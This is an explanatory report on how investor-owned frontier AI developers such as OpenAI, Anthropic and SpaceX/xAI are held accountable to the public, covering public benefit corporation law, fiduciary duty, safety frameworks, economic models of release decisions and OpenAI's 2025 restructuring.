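# Accountability of investor-owned frontier AI developers to the public

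## Who owns the frontier developers and what the law asks of their directors

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. Five American companies fit that description in late 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Alphabet, the parent of Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. All five raise money from investors who expect a return. Most also say they build AI for the good of humanity. Their accountability to the public depends on whether anyone outside the companies can hold them to that claim.

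Developers' commitments to humanity vary in wording and legal weight. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a comparison of company structures for the AI Now Institute, compares several versions. Google DeepMind gives its mission as "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI's charter, a public statement of principles, includes the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic wrote its version, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that binds its directors. The document a commitment appears in matters more than its wording. Google printed its old motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the motto had no legal force there, as Boston 25 News notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

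Investors matter because developing frontier AI is expensive. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to the amended prospectus Lévesque cites. She argues that this need for capital pushes all the leading companies toward the market's priorities, whatever their legal form.

### What accountability consists of

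One party is accountable to another when it must explain its conduct to the other, which can judge that conduct and impose consequences. Whether accountability exists in a given case depends on who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequences. A restaurant is accountable for its hygiene if it can lose its licence after a bad inspection. A company that publishes a yearly essay about its values is not accountable to the essay's readers, because they cannot penalise it.

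Shareholders come closest to holding directors fully accountable. Directors answer to them at annual meetings and in court, and unhappy shareholders can vote directors out, sue them or sell their shares. But directors answer mainly for how they handle shareholders' money, and at several frontier developers, founders or trustees hold the deciding votes.

Regulators can demand answers only on the subjects that legislators assign them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, polices the truthfulness of a prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. It does not judge whether the company is good for the world. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged the document's adequacy or accuracy. A company can therefore comply by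 disclosing its doubts. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, beside a warning that the company cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. After such a warning, failing to benefit humanity would almost certainly not bring legal liability, though a false statement of fact in the prospectus would.

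Courts hear a dispute only if someone with the right to sue, called standing, brings it. A person injured by a product may be able to sue over the injury, but the injury gives them no right to sue the company for abandoning its mission. Customers can leave, and business customers can enforce their contracts, but these remedies likewise concern the product and its terms, not the mission.

Employees have shown real power at least once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, staff threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and Altman had his job back within days. But the staff had no obligation to explain themselves to the public, and many of them held shares, so they would not necessarily use their leverage to advance OpenAI's mission.

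The general public has no vote in any of the five companies and usually no right to sue over a company's mission. It depends chiefly on legislators, regulators and, where a charity is involved, a state's attorney general to act for it. Some public officials also act as investors. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, whose office oversees the city's pension fund investments, complained in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that Anthropic's structure offers "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism".

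### Who owns the five companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and later turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form explained below. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes its directors. The company is still private. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that the company announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. OpenAI then delayed the plan, and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Until it publishes a prospectus, OpenAI does not have to disclose its shareholders to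 the public. The best known is Microsoft, which invested $10 billion within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Anthropic is further along toward a public listing. It made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and offered its shares at $70 to $78 each, with trading due to begin on 19 November. Amazon will own 14.7% of the company after the offering and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, which cites the amended filing. Both stakes are non-voting shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the filing does not individually name investors that own less than 5% and are not selling in the offering.

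xAI no longer stands alone. It started as a Nevada benefit corporation with the registered purpose of advancing scientific discovery and deepening understanding of the universe. The company merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, a Texas corporation, acquired the combined business with effect from 2 February 2026. SpaceX itself then went public in June, raising about $86 billion at a value of about $1.75 trillion. Anyone who now wants a stake in xAI has to buy shares in a company that also launches rockets.

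Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for years. Before listing, Google and Facebook both created supervoting shares, which carry extra votes and stayed largely with the founders, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which invest other people's savings, own large blocks of both companies' ordinary shares.

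| Company | Legal form | Listed or private | Largest investors | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation under a nonprofit (November 2026) | Private; confidential filing announced June 2026, listing delayed (November 2026) | Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (2025); no public register | OpenAI Foundation (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation (October 2026) | Trading due to start 19 November 2026 | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, both without votes (after the offering, November 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority, the founders choose the rest (November 2026) |
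| Alphabet | Ordinary for-profit corporation (November 2026) | Listed since 2004 | Vanguard and BlackRock funds; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin (2025) | Shareholders, with extra votes for the founders (arrangement in place since the 2004 listing) |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation (July 2025) | Listed since 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg; Vanguard and BlackRock funds (2025) | Shareholders, with extra votes for Zuckerberg (arrangement in place since the 2012 listing) |
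| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Texas for-profit corporation (June 2026) | Listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk, with about 82.4% of the votes (June 2026) | Holders of ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority; Musk has about 94% of that class (May 2026) |

The term "investor-owned" accurately describes who receives a frontier developer's profits, but the investors often do not choose its directors. Anthropic's two largest outside investors have no voting rights. Both also supply its cloud computing, and one of them, Google, competes with it directly through DeepMind.

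### Fiduciary duty

No matter who elects them, directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. They must not profit at the company's expense, and they must learn the relevant facts before making decisions. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders enforce it by voting and suing.

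Shareholders seldom win a suit over a decision that was merely bad. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess directors who decided carefully and without a conflict of interest. Alphabet's directors would probably win a shareholder suit whether they held back a profitable model on safety grounds or rushed it out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that some legal scholars therefore regard special corporate forms with a social purpose as nearly redundant.

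Directors' duty to shareholders constrains them more when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Twitter. He thinks its directors would have breached their duty by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to consider more than the price.

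Directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to the charity's purposes. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and typically only its directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duty. A nonprofit appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, so public officials have a legal means of holding OpenAI accountable that they lack at Meta or SpaceX.

### The public benefit corporation, step by step

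A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. More than 40 American states have some version of the form. Thousands of companies use it, but fewer than two dozen trade on a stock exchange, among them the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware PBCs, governed by the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

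The founders name one or more specific public benefits in the certificate of incorporation. Under § 365, the board must then manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The section sets no weights or order of priority. Suppose releasing a model now would earn $5 billion, while waiting six months would allow better tests for misuse. The board could truthfully say it had balanced the required interests whether it released the model or waited.

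A court would find that the directors met their duty if they were informed and disinterested, and if their decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To defeat them on the last condition, a plaintiff must show that no sensible person would approve the decision, not merely that it was wrong or that most sensible people would have decided otherwise.

The requirement that directors be "disinterested" is also weaker than it sounds. Under § 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with billions of dollars in shares can therefore count as disinterested when weighing profit against safety. If no conflict exists, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under two other provisions of Delaware law, which let companies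 shield directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs. A company's charter can set a stricter rule. Otherwise, a successful plaintiff might get a court order against the decision but would be unlikely to get money from the directors.

The intended beneficiaries gain no rights either, because under § 365(b) the public benefit provisions give directors no duty "to any person" on account of that person's interest in the benefit. OpenAI's charter refers to a fiduciary duty to humanity, but under the statute that governs OpenAI's company, no one can enforce such a duty on the basis of that interest.

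At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement covering the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, factual information on how the company did by those standards, and an assessment of its success. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its own certificate or bylaws require that. Once a company has many thousands of public shareholders, the statement will probably leak or appear in filings anyway, so a stock market listing may do more than the statute to make it public.

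### Who may sue, and what the threshold means in money

Under Section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue may bring a case over the balancing duty. For a company with shares on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

In a private company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake is worth $20 billion, which very few people or funds could put together. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would fall short by himself. He will have about 237 million shares after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and they would be worth about $18.5 billion at the top of the price range. OpenAI is private, so the 2% rule still applies to it.

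If the same $1 trillion company is listed, the threshold falls by a factor of 10,000, to $2 million of stock, or 0.0002% of the company. The $2 million figure is lower than 2% of the shares for any listed company worth more than $100 million. Press estimates of Anthropic's value at listing range from around $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. At its offering price, $2 million buys between about 25,600 and 28,600 shares, which a pension fund or a well-off individual can afford. Many observers expect going public to strain Anthropic's mission, but it also greatly increases the number of people who can sue its directors over that mission.

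It is hard to say how useful this right to sue is. The plaintiffs must still meet the ordinary conditions for a derivative suit, one that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, and then overcome the lenient standard. A shareholder with $2 million at stake may also prefer to sue because the board has given too much weight to humanity and too little to profit, which § 367 equally allows. Amazon and Google hold several times the required 2% of Anthropic's shares, since the statute counts outstanding shares whether or not they carry votes, but as suppliers and investors who gain from Anthropic's growth, they are unlikely to sue for more restraint. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found very little public litigation of any kind against directors over a company's purpose, so there is no body of rulings that would settle the matter.

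According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Nevada, unlike Delaware, lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. The Nevada rule would have applied to xAI in its original form. SpaceX's shareholders have less legal recourse than Anthropic's. Mint reported that SpaceX uses a Texas provision barring suits by holders of less than 3% of the stock, a threshold worth more than $50 billion at the June valuation, and that it sends other disputes to arbitration instead of class actions.

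Anthropic defends its structure as "carefully designed" to fulfil its mission, and it has gone beyond the statute by giving trustees the power to elect most of the board. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, and its seven founders say they will give away four-fifths of their wealth. Those gifts may do a lot of good, but they do not give anyone a say in how the company builds AI.

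Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, argues that the PBC form protects sincere companies by letting their directors pursue the mission without fear of a lawsuit. He compares it to a workout buddy, who makes you more likely to go to the gym but cannot make you go. That seems about right, since the statute permits restraint but does little to compel it, and a company can leave the form altogether. Allbirds, a shoe company with an environmental mission, dropped its PBC status in 2026 when it moved into AI computing infrastructure after a long fall in its share price.

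### Safety frameworks

Because the law leaves "the benefit of humanity" so open, companies write the more concrete promises themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties risk thresholds for its models to safeguards and release decisions. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Typically the company names dangerous abilities in advance, such as meaningfully helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company commits to having specific protections in place before release, and under some policies before further development. Outsiders can check at least part of this, unlike a mission statement, but the company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy. A breach does not by itself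 violate the balancing duty, though a PBC's board could adopt its framework as one of the standards in the two-yearly statement. A 2025 California law, SB 53, goes some way toward adding a consequence by requiring the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether any of this restrains the companies varies in strength. Legal and economic theory predicts how directors will act under pressure from investors, but it takes real cases to confirm those predictions. Corporate documents show who holds a power, and case histories show whether the holder used it when money was at stake. Lobbying and campaign finance records, which companies and political committees must file by law, show sums and subjects but not what people said in meetings. A gap between a company's public statements and its policy positions may reflect an honest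 change of mind rather than hypocrisy. Scorecards rest largely on what companies choose to publish. Outsiders with inside access can see more, but often on terms the company has set.

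## What legal and economic theory predicts

When a company's product harms people who neither bought it nor own shares in the company, economists call the harm an externality. Investors in a frontier developer receive the profits from a new model, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a serious accident or misuse. Courts can shift some of that cost to the company by making it pay damages, but it cannot pay more than it owns. Under limited liability, shareholders lose at most what they invested, so victims cannot recover the rest from them.

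Competition and the need for funding make this worse. A developer that holds a model back for more testing loses customers to rivals that do not, and one that needs new capital every year has to keep investors willing to provide it. Managers face these incentives even if they are decent people.

### A delay that costs $10 billion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $1 trillion could make a model safer by delaying its release for six months. The delay would cost the company $10 billion in profit and cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall by $50 billion (0.5% of $10 trillion), five times the cost of the delay. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall by only $5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion). Directors who count only the company's money would therefore release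 the model without the delay.

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the cost of the delay at $10 billion.

| Case | Company's expected saving | Society's expected saving | What a purely profit-seeking company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example as given | $5 billion | $50 billion | Ships |
| Company worth $3 trillion | $15 billion | $50 billion | Waits |
| Harm of $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Ships, which is also better for society |
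| Delay cuts the chance from 3% to 1% | $20 billion | $200 billion | Waits |
| Victims win damages one time in five | $1 billion | $50 billion | Ships |

The cap on liability matters only when the harm exceeds the company's assets, so it cannot explain carelessness about ordinary harms, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. The theory predicts such carelessness only if courts often fail to make companies pay, perhaps because victims cannot prove which model hurt them or lost too little to sue.

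The example also implies that bigger companies take more care, because they have more to lose. The company in the example would wait if it were worth more than $2 trillion. SpaceX, at its June listing value of about $1.75 trillion, would save $8.75 billion by waiting, which is not enough to stop it from shipping. If small developers with few assets were as careful as Alphabet, the cap on liability would probably not be driving anyone's behaviour.

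The $10 billion only roughly measures what society gives up by waiting, because some of it goes to rivals and so stays in the economy, while customers may lose something too. If customers lost more than $40 billion in benefits, society would also do better with an immediate release. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay might cut the overall chance of catastrophe only from 1% to 0.95%, saving society $5 billion instead of $50 billion.

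The most important assumption is that directors place no value on losses the company will not have to pay for. In the example, avoiding those losses accounts for $45 billion of the $50 billion that society saves by waiting. A board that valued them at just over 11 cents on the dollar would choose to wait. Directors' legal duties allow that choice, so investor ownership does not force a board to ship. The outcome depends on how hard investors and others push the board to ignore outsiders' losses.

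### How the profit motive gets back in

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. They think companies should weigh the harm they do, because regulators cannot catch everything and because avoiding a harm, such as pollution from burning coal, is often cheaper than cleaning it up.

Their model explains why shareholders who agree with this may still let a clean company become a polluter. Suppose a woman owns 100 shares in a clean company, each worth $50, and a bidder who plans to run it in a polluting way offers $60. She gains $1,000 by selling. Her 100 shares almost certainly will not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she does not feel responsible for the pollution and sells, as do enough others for the bid to succeed. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the polluting,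 more profitable strategy themselves, so that no bidder can offer more. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so a company can make this change without any bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from dispersed shareholders through clauses in the company's charter, shares with extra votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that it did not solve the problem, because both companies then gave large shareholdings to their employees and suppliers. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, have the same interest in profit as ordinary shareholders but can also cripple the company by leaving.

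Equity makes employees more willing to take risks with their company. Employees on salary alone prefer a stable employer, since a reckless gamble could cost them their jobs and would not raise their pay if it worked, but employees with shares gain a lot if it works. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about the year before a sale of employees' shares in February 2024. Its engineers could also find other work easily, so they had little to fear from a failed gamble. Microsoft was in a similar position as an investor that also supplied OpenAI's computing. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

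On this theory, the OpenAI board had to reverse its 2023 dismissal of Altman because staff and Microsoft together had more power than the people formally in charge. The chapter labels this account speculation. Employees' threat to leave would have protected their shares, but they may have made it because they admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. Decisions where safety and share value conflicted would provide better evidence. The superstakeholder explanation would be weaker if employees with large holdings repeatedly pushed for delays that cost them money, or if companies that paid staff mostly in cash drifted just as fast.

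A company could tie employees' share awards to safety, so that employees receive fewer shares if accidents happen. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from the company's social goals is a poor choice to measure it. Share awards also typically pay out over about three years, while some dangers might take decades to appear. The company could also issue a bond that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, and use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. But it would have to find investors willing to lend on those terms, and private startups cannot sell such bonds to the general public.

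### What formal control is worth

In a *Harvard Business Review* article in December 2023, shortly after the OpenAI crisis, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued that OpenAI needs so much cash that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes this passage in setting out the standard critique. Tallarita also doubted that independence from investors is enough. Directors whom investors cannot fire are less likely to do what investors want, but he asked whether they are "more likely to choose what is best for society". An independent director might be ignorant, timid or attached to an eccentric idea of the public good.

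In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Gad Weiss uses "Aligned Structuring" to mean arranging a startup's control and profits so that the public interest takes priority. He calls the outsiders who receive control "Alignment Stewards". He thinks policymakers should encourage such structures only if they improve decisions without costing society more than they save.

Weiss uses a numerical example to show why good stewards may give in to investors. A perfectly public-spirited steward controls a startup with one product, and a safety feature would add 10 to the product's value to society. An investor threatens to cut off funding unless the startup releases the product at once without the feature. Losing the funding would close the company, an outcome worth 0.

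- If the product is worth -15 without the feature and -5 with it, the steward never releases it, and the threat changes nothing.
- If it is worth -5 without the feature and 5 with it, the steward lets the company close, and society loses a product worth 5.
- If it is worth 5 without the feature and 15 with it, the steward releases the less safe product, because 5 is better than 0. The threat has cost society 10.

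In the last case, giving in is the best choice left even for an honest and clear-headed steward, and only one determined to reduce risk whatever the consequences would refuse. The example depends on a believable threat, however. An investor that closes a company also destroys its own stake, and a sought-after company can find another investor. Weiss accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic had unusual bargaining power early on, but notes that investors gained leverage at OpenAI as its need for capital grew. His account would look weaker if a steward refused an important investor or supplier over a release and the company still raised money on similar terms.

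Stewards can also make honest mistakes. Weiss separates the losses caused by decision-makers' conflicts of interest from those caused by their incompetence, and he thinks a steward may reduce the first but increase the second. If an AI system controls nuclear missiles, anyone can see that losing control of it would be a disaster, but judging how likely that is takes deep technical knowledge, which the founders probably have and the steward may lack. If an AI system picks music, the technology may be easy to understand and the social effects hard to foresee, so a steward with a background in public policy could do better than an engineer. The risk of such mistakes is one reason some people want outside experts to audit developers' safety controls.

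Weiss is also sceptical of caps on investors' profits, which OpenAI used until its 2025 restructuring, because a cap does little to restrain an investor that mainly wants to get early access to the technology or sell its cloud computing. By his figures, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, and only 11% of the 79 corporate venture funds in one survey put financial returns ahead of strategic goals.

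A cap on returns can lead an investor to oppose a safety measure that would raise the company's expected value. In another of Weiss's examples, an investor owns half of a startup worth $100 million, and the startup could add a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. The feature adds $5 million on average, so an investor without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it. An investor capped at $50 million gains nothing from the good outcome and loses $5 million in the bad one, so they expect to lose $2.5 million and oppose it.

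Weiss concludes that Aligned Structuring is "a very fragile" concept and sees little added value in the public benefit corporation form. He studies the logic of these structures and does not try to measure the effects of OpenAI's or Anthropic's structure. His argument gives good reason not to trust a structure merely because it exists, but it does not show how often stewards have quietly changed a decision.

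### Guardians who answer to nobody

Unlike most of these critics, who worry that guardians of a company's mission will do too little, Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, worry that they may do too much. They use "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission, and call them "agents without principals". A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for any pay scheme to reward guardians for pursuing it well, and investors cannot remove guardians who pursue it badly.

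They find only three companies whose investors and guardians had sharply conflicting goals from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it kept control of finances and operations but agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their differences in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence, because they considered sales in the occupied territories contrary to the mission.

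Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response. Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a summary of the research. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner the rights to sell the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter call this combination of harm to investors and harm to the mission "double trouble". They think the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the board tried to remove Altman and lost most of its members instead.

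The ice cream case is limited evidence against powerful guardians, because the directors could announce a decision but Unilever controlled the business and could reverse it. Guardians with full control might have succeeded. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. The evidence also comes from only two cases, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of them.

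Companies such as Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk have done well under trust or foundation control, and *Amoral Drift* cites research finding that foundation-owned firms are relatively profitable in general. Fried and Reiter reply that the bodies controlling Hershey and Novo Nordisk exist partly to make money for their beneficiaries, so they seldom have reason to fight investors. A better counterexample would be a company whose controlling trustees or directors blocked a profitable product, kept their positions and left the public safer. Ben & Jerry's may have had smaller successes of this kind during its quiet decades, but outsiders could not have seen them.

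Fried and Reiter see some merit in Anthropic's arrangement, which lets a large enough majority of investors remove its guardians. They acknowledge that this "kill switch", as they call it, makes guardians more likely to do too little. It also makes guardians accountable to investors rather than to the people an AI accident would hurt. The public is poorly served by guardians who answer to shareholders as well as by those who answer to nobody. Fried and Reiter's argument is a good reason to doubt self-appointed guardians, but it does not make investors a better substitute.

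### Shareholders who might want caution

The worked example assumes that shareholders own only the developer, but many own shares across the whole stock market. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of the developer and 1% of every other listed company. The $10 billion delay costs the fund $100 million and reduces the expected losses on its stake in the developer by $50 million. If the catastrophe would also wipe out $4 trillion of value at other companies, the delay reduces the fund's expected losses there by another $200 million, so the fund should favor the delay. The fund gains from the delay as long as the other companies would lose more than $1 trillion, a tenth of the total harm. Sales lost to listed rivals also hurt the fund less, since it owns part of the rivals.

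The same reasoning can favour speed, because the fund owns part of the gains if a new model raises profits across the economy. In the example, the fund would prefer immediate release if a delay postponed more than $15 billion of profit at other companies. Share prices also leave out much of what people care about, such as deaths in countries where the fund owns little.

Even a fund that wants AI developers to be cautious may lack the power to make them so. Musk controls SpaceX and holds much of his wealth in its shares, so he is not diversified as a pension fund is. Founders' extra votes limit what Vanguard and BlackRock can do at Alphabet and Meta. Fried and Reiter cite Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, who argues that the political forces that blocked progressive laws in the United States also blocked shareholders' attempts to push companies in the same direction. If voting records showed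 that large diversified funds regularly opposed well-drafted proposals for closer oversight of AI risk, their interest in a safe economy would not be doing much to restrain developers.

Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, and they are more likely to do so once it is listed on a stock market. Weiss notes that managers who misrepresent how they balance safety against returns may commit securities fraud. The US rule also covers private share sales, but venture capitalists rarely sue founders because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. Public shareholders don't have that reason to hold back when the share price falls. Accidents can also bring bad publicity, damages and new regulation, so directors often have a business reason to take care.

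These lawsuits do not protect anyone from a dangerous decision that the company has described honestly, and any damages go to shareholders. They might also lead a cautious legal department to have the company say less about safety. The argument would fail if a listed developer badly overstated its precautions, suffered a serious incident as a result, and faced neither a lawsuit nor a fall in its share price.

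### Capital as the price of influence

Developers often defend taking investors' money by arguing that a careful company without capital would have no influence. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in donations when it started in 2015. By 2019 its directors had decided donations would not be enough and created a for-profit arm to accept $1 billion from Microsoft, which later committed up to $13 billion. A charity that fell far behind could still publish research, but it would have no frontier model of its own to withhold from release.

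Some of the reasoning for this defence comes from Weiss, who argues that restrictions on control and profit make a startup less attractive to investors and engineers, so it may develop less of everything, including useful and safe products. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies will do little good if rivals without them take up every opportunity the guarded companies abandon. This is the 0.95% case in the worked example, where the careful company pays for a delay that makes the world barely safer.

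But a careful company that raises money to keep up also adds to the competitive pressure on its rivals, and its investors expect a return on the larger sum. The defence works only if the company makes the frontier safer than it would otherwise be, for example by developing safeguards that rivals copy or by showing customers and legislators that slower releases are affordable. If a developer with a strong mission took the same risks as its rivals and released models just as fast, and none of its safeguards spread to other companies, its capital would not have made the public any safer.

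## What OpenAI's legal documents let its foundation do

OpenAI has used this defence both times it changed its legal form. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its directors added a for-profit arm with capped investor returns in 2019, and in December 2024 they proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI's lawyers later argued at trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and their agreements with it now define much of what the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can do.

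### How the plan changed

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board managed the business directly and had to put the mission ahead of profit. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit had reserved the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided never to sell it. These details come from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by three lawyers and campaigners and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the restructuring.

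The December 2024 plan would have handed the business to a PBC, while the nonprofit hired its own staff and funded work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder, with a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion and no special power over the company.

In April 2025 more than 30 people, including legal scholars, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. Two of the signatories, Dorff and Whitmer, argued in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025) that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose, and that directors picked by a nonprofit may do so too. They also warned that the attorneys general might lose their power over the business. An attorney general can sue a nonprofit that neglects its mission, but winning the case achieves little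 if the nonprofit no longer runs anything.

The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

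OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office credits its own prompting and that of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Her office has reason to claim credit, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in talks with the two states, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The campaign's effect is harder to isolate, though OpenAI also mentioned concerns from civil society. In late October both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court.

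The table compares the three structures, using Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the foundation appoints |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% (2023 reporting) | About 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
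| Profit above the old cap | Goes to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap, but the foundation may receive more shares |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No provision | No special right for the foundation |

Investors gained much from the change, because their returns are no longer capped and AGI is now treated like any other product. The public officials preserved the nonprofit's power over the board and gave it a veto on safety. Not For Private Gain calls the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That seems fair as a comparison with the first plan, but the foundation has much less authority than it had under the 2019 structure.

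### Control over the board

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement with nearly the same terms the next day. The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it keeps them, only its board can appoint the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC), and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue certain new shares with a vote on directors.

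The foundation can remove directors, but the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove one with two-thirds of their votes. Shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. If the foundation's stake fell to 15%, the others would need only about 78%. In either case, shareholders could remove a director they found too cautious, but the foundation would choose the replacement.

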